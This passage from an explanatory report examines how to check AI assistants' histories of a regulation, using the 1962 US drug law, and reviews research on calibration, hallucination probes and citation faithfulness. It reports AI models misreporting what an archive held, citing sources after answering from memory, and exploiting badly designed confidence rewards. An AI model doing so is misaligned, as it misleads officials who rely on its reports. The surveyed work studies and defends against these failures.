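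In process tracing, political scientists work out what evidence they would expect if each explanation were true, then look for it. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera classified tests by how much a pass or a failure proves. Failing a "hoop test" rules out an explanation, but passing doesn't prove it right. Checking the order of events is a hoop test, because a cause can't come after its effect. Passing a "smoking-gun test" is strong evidence for an explanation, but failing it proves little. A 1960 memo in which Kefauver told his staff to add an effectiveness rule as a way to lower prices would be a smoking gun, but not finding one wouldn't rule out that motive, because people often have motives they never write down.

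The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how well it separates the rival explanations:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the evidence if its rival is true)

For example, President Kennedy's letter of April 1962 counts against the claim that thalidomide persuaded him to support the effectiveness provisions, but doesn't rule it out. The letter doesn't mention the drug, although doctors had linked it to birth defects months earlier. Suppose he would have left it out 40 percent of the time if it had persuaded him, and 90 percent of the time if something else had. The omission would then lower the probability that thalidomide persuaded him from 50 to about 31 percent. These percentages are guesses meant to illustrate the reasoning.

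The same method supports the claim that thalidomide was a cause of the law's passage. If Kefauver's campaign on prices had been enough, the bill should have had strong support before July 1962, and his compulsory licensing proposal would have had a better chance of surviving. But the bill lacked support, and the licensing proposal failed. The evidence that the bill lacked support comes from a later interview with the FDA's historian, so a careful researcher would also look for records from the spring of 1962.

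### The seven claims

The table shows the results of these checks for the three faulty claims in the false history of the drug law. The other four claims pass the checks that apply to them.

| Claim | Do the things it names exist? | Does a source appear to support it? | Do the dates fit? | Does it hold up against other explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Thalidomide's birth defects led to the hearings | Yes | Yes, if the checker drops "led" | No, the hearings opened about two years earlier | No, the hearings began as an inquiry into prices |
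| 5. Kefauver wrote his bill to prevent another thalidomide | Yes | Yes in *Time*, no in his speech | No, he introduced the bill first | No, he gave prices as the main reason |
| 7. Congress adds a test after a disaster that the test would have prevented | Yes, though it names only Congress | Partly, since the 1938 law fits | Yes, the 1962 law followed the publicity | No, thalidomide worked as a sedative |

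An existence check catches none of the three errors. A check against sources may catch claims 4 and 5, depending on which pages the program retrieves and whether it keeps the causal link. Comparing dates catches both but misses claim 7, the lesson. To reject that claim, someone has to ask whether an effectiveness test would have stopped thalidomide.

A different false claim about motive could pass every check. Suppose claim 5 had said that Kefauver held the hearings to prepare for a presidential run. The dates fit, some pharmacy editors suspected it at the time, and a politician with that motive would be unlikely to admit it in a speech. Checking the records can show that the evidence is weak, but probably can't disprove the claim. A brief should present it as a suspicion and identify who held it.

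### Cost and missing records

Automated checking is fairly cheap. Huang and colleagues' agent cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $23 for a history with 20 claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to 21 cents each but lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 76.3 percent.

Building the benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of review. At that rate, checking 20 claims would take more than eight hours, so a researcher with only an hour should start with the causes and motives that the recommendation depends on and leave the uncontroversial dates until last.

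Access to records can also cost money. Liu and colleagues report that the official system for US federal court records charges by the page and that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search. About a fifth of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, but it doesn't allow automated agents to use it.

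The most useful documents for establishing a motive may be closed to researchers. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold many internal discussions that are less than 25 years old. The reasons for a recent rule may be in those discussions, while the public record contains only the agency's official explanation.

Search tools can also hide how much they have left out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search that listed 20 documents from 1920 out of 4,772 matches. The assistant reported that the archive held exactly 20. All three AI verifiers rejected this answer when the search results stated that thousands more documents matched, but a checker that sees only the list has no way to know that it is incomplete.

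How much a failed search proves depends on how likely the search was to find the document if it existed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a memo explaining a threshold exists. If the archive is well indexed and a search would find such a memo 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If the archive kept a fifth of that office's files, the probability falls only to about 44 percent.

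Some reasons were never written down. Two officials might have settled on a threshold of 50 employees over the phone, leaving only the number in the regulation. In that case a thorough search can't confirm or refute the assistant's explanation, and the brief should say that the reason is unknown.

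## Whether the model's confidence can be trusted

Checking a history with 20 claims can take a working day, so an official would save time if the assistant could flag the doubtful ones. Most assistants will give a percentage for their confidence in each claim if asked. These percentages are useful if they match how often the claims are true and if false claims get lower percentages than true ones.

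The first property is calibration. If an assistant makes ten claims about a rule, states 90 percent confidence in each, and seven are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group claims by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of claims that were true, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In this example all ten claims are in one group, so the error is 0.20.

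The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. At 90 percent confidence, each true claim adds 0.01 and each false claim adds 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the assistant had stated 70 percent for every claim, the score would have been 0.21, the lowest possible with the same confidence for every claim.

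But stating 70 percent confidence in every claim doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. If the assistant had stated 90 percent for the seven true claims and 20 percent for the three false ones, its Brier score would have been 0.019. Researchers measure how well confidence separates true claims from false ones with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

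ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 percent would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Some questions asked for a particular word in a well-known book, which is a little like asking for a detail in an old committee report, since the answer is on record but few people would know it by heart. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 overall and was severely overconfident on these questions.

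The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so some of the differences between models reflect how much they knew.

### Seven claims at 90 percent

Small doubts about individual claims add up in a history. If an account contains seven claims, as the false history of the 1962 drug law does, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent.

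In practice, the claims in a history are not independent. Claim 4 (that thalidomide led to Kefauver's hearings) and claim 5 (that he wanted to prevent another thalidomide) rely on the same mistaken order of events, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too. When errors cluster, more histories are entirely right than if errors were independent, but the bad ones contain several errors.

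If we know only that each of seven claims has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. It is 90 percent if the errors always occur together. If no two errors ever occur together, it is 30 percent, because the seven 10 percent chances of error add up to 70 percent. An assistant that states 90 percent confidence in an answer should therefore make clear whether the figure applies to a typical claim or to the entire account.

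### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when someone repeats the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of uncertainty. They have the model answer a question several times, and software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is

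−Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose an official asks ten times why a ministry set a reporting threshold at 50 employees. Seven answers say it wanted to spare small firms, two say its computers could not process more reports, and one says it copied another country. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30, and ten answers with the same meaning would give 0.

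Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79. A simpler version that treated different wordings as different answers scored 0.69. For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared several answers to each question.

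Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time. If a model has learned from many web pages that thalidomide led to Kefauver's hearings, it may repeat that error in all ten answers, and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change for no good reason. Consistent errors seem common in policy questions, since taking the most frequent of ten answers barely raised accuracy in Yanjie He's trials.

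The method can also raise false alarms. In one example, some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others only the year, so the software counted them as different answers. A question about motives could cause the same problem. Kefauver's speech gave both high prices and the danger to patients as reasons for reviewing effectiveness, so if some answers named one reason and some the other, the model would look uncertain even though each answer was partly right.

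### Reading the model's activations

As a model writes, it computes numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether the text is false. It can run while the model is writing, without running a search or having the model answer the same question repeatedly.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers about subjects including science, famous people and landmark court cases. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not. On Llama-3.3-70B's long answers, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text.

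Probes trained on short trivia answers do much worse. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small models and tested them on other question sets. To keep the probes from relying on clues such as answer length, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to tell whether that label was right.

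| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on many subjects (Obeso) | Similar long answers | 0.87–0.90 |
| Long answers on many subjects (Obeso) | Long medical answers, a new subject | 0.87–0.91 |
| Trivia answers (Bhandari) | New trivia questions | 0.69–0.76 |
| Trivia answers (Bhandari) | HaluEval questions | 0.68–0.74 |
| Trivia answers (Bhandari) | PopQA, on lesser-known subjects | 0.57–0.68 |

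The last row is probably the closest match to questions about minor regulations, and the weakest of those probes was only slightly better than guessing. But the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and they often answered PopQA questions by asking what the user meant, which the researchers' software marked as wrong. The medical result is more encouraging. Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model could check another model's text almost as well as text from the model it was built on, so an office could in principle use an open model to check a commercial one.

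Even the best probe would give an official many false alarms. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 10 percent of real names, dates and citations, it caught about 72 percent of false ones. In a report with 100 such details, ten of them false, it would flag about seven false details and nine real ones. The labels used to calculate these figures are also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling process caught 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details.

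A more serious problem for institutional history is that these probes target invented details. Obeso and colleagues describe false relationships between real things as the core limitation of their approach, and Claim 4 has this form. The same probes could also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems that contained no invented names, so they might still detect false claims about historical causes, but nobody has shown that they do.

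Other recent work also gives reasons for caution. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that the pattern a probe detects differs between subject areas, so a probe needs new training examples for each. *Grounding Probes* (2026) makes no claim about specialised fields such as law and finance. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which mainly tested short factual questions, reports that in every model above 410 million parameters, the probabilities the model gave to its own words detected errors better than probes did. Probes could, however, give a warning before the model had written anything.

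Probes can also help models correct themselves. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to find doubtful details in long answers by Gemma-3-12B, then asked the model to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the replies, and the researchers trained the model on those scores. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on questions about subjects such as law, economics and history. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors, while most came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. An office that used the trained model without the probes would therefore lose most of the benefit.

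### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also train a model to state a well-calibrated percentage. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and receives

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80 percent confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

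If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The model's expected reward is highest when the confidence it states, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. With a 70 percent chance of being right, it can expect 0.49 if it states 70 percent and 0.45 if it states 90. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

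Not every reward for honest confidence has this second property. Suppose developers replaced the squared gap with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would then earn about −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer would earn almost 0 if the model stated almost no confidence in it. A model that gave 1959 and 1960 equal odds as the start of Kefauver's hearings could therefore earn more by answering with an obviously wrong year, such as 1066, and stating almost no confidence in it.

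Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to exploit badly designed rewards on realistic sets of questions. Models can also exploit the RLCR formula if developers give the squared gap more weight than correctness. Tan and colleagues proved that rewards built from Kalai and colleagues' t/(1 − t) penalty avoid the problem.

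Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required it to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so the task somewhat resembles working from an incomplete archive. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers:

| | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
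| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six unfamiliar sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six unfamiliar sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, reducing it to 3 percentage points with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, confidence was still off by 21 points on average, which is too much for an official to take the percentages literally. None of these questions were about the history of a rule, so it would be unwise to expect an error as low as 3 points on questions that are.

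Later researchers have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes similar training with a 14-billion-parameter model, whose average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69 and 81 percent. The researchers note that they did little to tune these runs. They had more success teaching the model to state confidence figures derived from a probe, which reduced the calibration error to 0.031 on familiar questions.

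*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a model learns only from the confidence figures it produces during training, which is a likely obstacle to calibration. If the model nearly always states more than 90 percent, it rarely tries 40 percent and so rarely learns when that figure would have received a higher reward.

### Tests that give credit for declining

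A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. The company Artificial Analysis tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law and the humanities and social sciences. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer carries no penalty. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

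Scores have since risen sharply, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 on the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In late 2026, the leaders on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

The net score alone does not show how often a model answers wrongly, which matters to a policy office. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of questions correctly, more than any other model, so its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent wrongly. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent, which together with its net score implies that it answered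 about 59 percent of questions correctly and only about 5 percent wrongly.

Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore be more useful to someone who checks every answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon would be safer for someone who checks few. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but a low rate isn't enough by itself. On the original version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

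These results are good evidence that newer models are better at recognising when they don't know a fact. They are weaker evidence that this improvement extends to questions about motives and causes, because a model may answer those with a plausible story that appeared many times in its training data.

### What readers think the model knows

A well-calibrated model doesn't help much if readers can't see how uncertain it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to 301 Americans and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had calculated internally but not displayed.

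The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain the model wrote that it was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). People trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them recognise errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". An official who asks for a fuller history may become more confident in it without getting better at judging whether it is true.

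Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to estimate the effect of such matching. In these ratings, people were better calibrated and better at recognising errors. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. Policy staff who see "I am not sure", however, can check the archive.

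The models are now old, but the experiment is still relevant because newer models can also write doubtful and certain claims in the same confident tone.

### Confidence in causes and motives

None of these researchers measured whether a model's confidence was calibrated for claims about why an institution acted. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) came closest by including questions that required causal reasoning about the environment and climate. It tested whether programs that look for errors in a model's reasoning actually assess the reasoning. In one test, the performance of several programs changed greatly when the researchers replaced the model's final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged, which suggests that these programs had relied on the final answer. Such a program might approve a history because it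 ends with the right law and date, even if its explanation is false.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on causes. Suppose a history contains 15 dates and names, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, and five motives, each with a 50 percent chance. Overall, 80 percent of such claims will be true. A model that states 80 percent confidence in every claim is calibrated on average but is overconfident about the motives by 30 points.

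To find this error, researchers would have to measure calibration for motives separately, using a large set of motives already known to be true or false. Where historians disagree about a motive, they can't supply a definite answer. Researchers could more easily test the model's confidence that Kefauver gave a particular reason in his speech, because the speech can be checked, than its confidence that this was his real reason.

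An assistant that gives a separate confidence for each claim is at least more useful than one that gives a single figure for the whole answer. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model split an answer into claims of no more than 15 words and scored each claim. They based each score on the model's stated confidence or the probabilities of its words, and in some tests also on how often the claim reappeared when the model answered again. They then adjusted the scores using questions with known answers.

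On trivia questions, this method gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for a standard adjustment applied to whole answers. But its AUC was lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.77, so the percentages matched actual accuracy more closely on average but were less useful for finding the false claims. On questions designed around common misconceptions and false premises, the calibration error rose to 0.412, compared with 0.118 for the standard adjustment. Abbasli and colleagues explain that GPT-4o was confidently wrong and their method reproduced its confidence. Having models cross-examine the answer for contradictions reduced the error to 0.112. They conclude that confidence alone is not enough for such questions, and that an assistant also needs to look for evidence. A question about how thalidomide led to Kefauver's hearings would fall into this group because its premise is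 false.

For a history, the assistant should give the events and the link between them separate figures. A true account of the drug law might look like this, with percentages chosen for illustration:

| Claim | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Kefauver's hearings opened in December 1959 | 99% | Almost none |
| They began as an inquiry into drug prices | 95% | He may have had wider aims from the start |
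| Lower prices were his main reason for the effectiveness rule | 70% | His speech also mentions danger to patients |
| The law would have failed without thalidomide | 75% | Nobody can observe what would have happened |

Simple arithmetic can catch mistakes in these figures. A claim that one event caused another can't be more likely than either event, so an assistant that gives a 60 percent chance that a meeting took place can't consistently give an 80 percent chance that the meeting led to a rule. Doubt about the history also carries over to any lesson drawn from it. Suppose an official would repeal a rule only if two claims were both true. If the first has a 70 percent chance of being true, and the second has an 80 percent chance when the first is true, there is only a 56 percent chance that the case for repeal is sound.

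The assistant should also explain why its confidence is low. If it gives a motive a 50 percent chance of being right because two good sources disagree, the official can report both views. If it gives the same figure because it has found no source and is guessing, someone still has to look for the records.

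## Answers that show where each claim came from

An official can use a confidence figure to decide which claims to doubt, and a citation to check them. A citation to a real document that supports the claim can still mislead if the model answered from memory and then found a page that agreed. Researchers call a citation faithful if the model drew on the cited document for its answer.

Developers can guarantee fairly easily that cited papers exist. *ATTRICITE* (2026), for example, describes a small model that can't cite invented papers because it may cite only those it has retrieved and matched to an academic index. Faithfulness is harder to establish because faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers therefore have to look inside the model. Other researchers change the documents and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

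### Citations added after the fact

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers first and then looks for support.

To test for this, the researchers had Command R+, a model built to give cited answers, answer questions using Wikipedia passages. They copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a document the model had not cited for it, and asked again. The model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when the researchers had chosen it at random, and 57 percent of the time when the model had earlier judged it relevant but left it uncited. The 57 percent figure shows only how often planting the phrase led the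 model to cite the document, though it is sometimes read as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted a case only if the citation for the same sentence moved. This happened for 9 to 15 percent of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the doctored summary could count as following instructions, because it now contained the claim.

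Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They changed a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and asked the question again. A model that gave the changed fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original had answered from memory. Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers the researchers could classify came from memory. Four of the models attached citations to at least 89 percent of these answers, about as often as to their other answers.

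The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date. With Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5 percent for a change of 2 to 5 years and 17.6 percent for a change of more than a century. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 13.2 percent of the facts it could supply without documents, compared with 2.9 percent of the others. The problem may therefore be worse for a famous law than for an obscure regulation.

Software that checked whether the passages supported the answers did no better than guessing at identifying answers the model had given from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer, so the answer passes the check. That makes sense for ordinary documents, but in this test the researchers had removed the remembered date from every passage. A good checker should have detected that the date was missing, so the result partly reflects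 a weak checker.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, handled about a quarter of cases as a careful researcher would. It gave both the altered date and the one it had learned in training, and noted that the source looked wrong.

When the cited page supports the claim, it mostly doesn't matter what the model used to produce a date. It matters more for a motive, because a model can usually find a page that supports the motive it started with. If an assistant's training led it to describe the 1962 drug law as a response to thalidomide, it could cite Hamburg's article for the FDA and never open Kefauver's speech. The citation would pass a check, and the official would not learn that better evidence supported a different motive.

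### How well current systems cite

Deep research agents usually link to real, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support what the agents write. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports. Their software extracted each citation and the sentences attached to it, fetched the page, and had an LLM judge decide whether it was relevant and whether it supported the facts. These are six of the 14:

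| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The first two columns can mislead because they measure what a hurried reader would check.

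A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim, if the page left it out, or if the judge was unsure, so the last column does not measure how many claims were false. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The researchers drew on 130 questions, but every model's completion rate is a multiple of 1/30, so the main results may come from only 30. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

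When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support for cited claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates of working links and relevant links both stayed above 92 percent. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. An official who asks for a more thorough history may therefore get one with weaker citations.

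Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten models on a task closer to policy work. They wrote 4,097 multiple-choice questions from 576 public-sector web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, on matters such as who qualifies for a benefit. The models could search the web before answering. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option out of eight and no wrong ones. Accuracy ranged from 45 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 78 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93 percent on a sample of 150 questions.

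On average, 63 to 71 percent of the pages a model cited were on government sites with authority over the question. Citing these sites didn't guarantee correct answers. GPT-5.4-mini was among the best at citing them but ranked seventh in accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate but cited them less often. Official sites can also be wrong about history, as the FDA's articles on the 1962 law show.

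In most failures, the model had not read the right page. It never searched in 34.5 percent of failures, and in another 37.6 percent it searched but did not find the page the question came from. When the researchers gave the models that page, fewer than 5 percent of each model's errors remained. Letting models search repeatedly raised accuracy by 10 points over answering from memory, while a single retrieval step added less than 1 point. Encyclopedia passages had a similarly weak effect on the Chinese examination questions. The answer to each CIVI question was on one page, but a regulation's history may be spread over a speech, a committee report and a letter.

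### Training models to cite better

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding only right answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could have detected a change of about 7 percentage points but might have missed a smaller one. Khan and Bhuyan propose running their planted-words test during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

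Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citation itself, and need no human labels to do it. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a statement and proposes up to ten sets of sentences to cite for it.
2. For each set, the software removes the cited sentences from the document and measures how likely the model is to write the same statement.
3. It then keeps only the cited sentences and measures this again.
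4. It selects the set with the highest reward, and the researchers train the model to prefer that set to its original choice.

The reward is

log(probability with only the cited sentences) − log(probability with the cited sentences removed)

Suppose the probability is 0.20 with only the cited sentences and 0.02 without them. The reward is then about 2.3, using natural logarithms. If the model has already learned the fact, the probability without the cited sentences might be 0.18, and the reward falls to about 0.1.

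Training and selection together raised the average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100 on five tasks, one of which was summarising government reports. GPT-4o assigned these scores by judging whether the cited text supported each statement, so they measure support, not faithfulness. Abbas and colleagues tested each half of the reward as a way to detect answers from memory, and both were weak, with average AUCs of 0.59 and 0.67.

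Later methods deal with longer chains of evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) breaks a hard question into single facts. The agent gets credit for a fact only if it names the people or things involved, its cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. A right answer scores 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its share of passing facts compares with that of the agent's best attempt at the same question, while a wrong answer scores zero.

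The researchers compared versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions with an average of 10.1 facts each. Before this stage of training, cited pages supported an average of 6.2 of those facts. Training on right answers alone lowered that to 5.3, while training with the citation reward raised it to 6.6. On a difficult search test, the citation reward raised accuracy from 20.5 to 24.8 percent, and the answer-only reward lowered it to 18.9 percent.

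The connection test has a serious gap when it is used on a history. It links two facts if they mention the same person or thing, so it would connect "doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects" and "thalidomide led Kefauver to open hearings", even though the second gives a false cause. The support check would have to catch that error, and a loose one might not. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another training method for deep research agents, rates a statement as fully supported if the source backs "most information" in it. Under that rule, a sentence that names the right senator and hearings but gives a false cause could pass.

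### Training models to admit that the sources are silent

A model also needs a reason to stop when it finds nothing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the scores that Kalai and colleagues proposed for a confidence threshold of 50 percent. With retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B produced these averages on four sets of questions:

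| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reward that treats declining as neutral | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model gave about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer false ones per 100 questions than it did with the ordinary reward. That is worthwhile for a policy office, which can look up a missing answer more easily than it can notice a false one. An office that wanted even fewer errors could ask developers to penalize them more heavily.

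But this reward doesn't consider where an answer came from. A correct answer earns the full point even if no retrieved document supports it and the model relied on memory. *GRACE* (2026) addresses this by requiring the model to quote the sentences it relied on when the documents are sufficient. When they aren't, the model has to label the answer as coming from its own knowledge, though it may still offer its best attempt. For institutional history, that label could stop an official from mistaking a story from the model's memory for a documented one.

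### Using the training data as a source

Some researchers want models to cite the documents they learned from in training. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each document during training, then taught the model to give that identifier when it answered a question. This worked on invented biographies if the model saw varied versions of the documents. Later work, such as *Cite Pretrain* (2025), used real documents and also taught the model to recall facts when given their source. A model that names a document from memory is still making a prediction, so somebody has to open the document to check it.

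Fine-tuning can help a model cite law more accurately from memory. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, first trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 answers that cited Chinese statutes correctly. They then trained it over three rounds to prefer those answers to its own faulty ones, dropping questions it had mastered. The share of its statute citations with the right name, number and wording rose from 6.5 to 38.4 percent, compared with 16 percent for GPT-4o. More than three-fifths of the trained model's citations were still wrong in some way, which suggests that an assistant should retrieve a rule's text instead of reciting it from memory.

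Other tools search the training data after the model has answered. The Allen Institute for AI's *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds long or unusual passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data of the institute's open OLMo models, and shows the matching documents within seconds. Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders can't do this for most commercial assistants.

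A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear on a thousand pages, and the model may have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently. To be certain, researchers would have to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changed, which is far too expensive to do routinely. A match doesn't prove that the claim is true either, since the matching pages may all be mistaken. But the tool could help researchers find where a false story came from.

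### The drug law with its sources

A provenance-faithful answer to the question of why American law requires proof that a drug works could begin with two sentences. The requirement comes from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver introduced in 1961, mainly to lower drug prices. Publicity about thalidomide in July 1962 helped the bill pass. The assistant would then show its evidence:

| Claim | Passage | Type of source | Label |
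|---|---|---|---|
| The hearings began around December 1959 | Kennedy's letter of 10 April 1962, on 28 months of investigation and hearings | Official letter from the time | Inference, by counting back |
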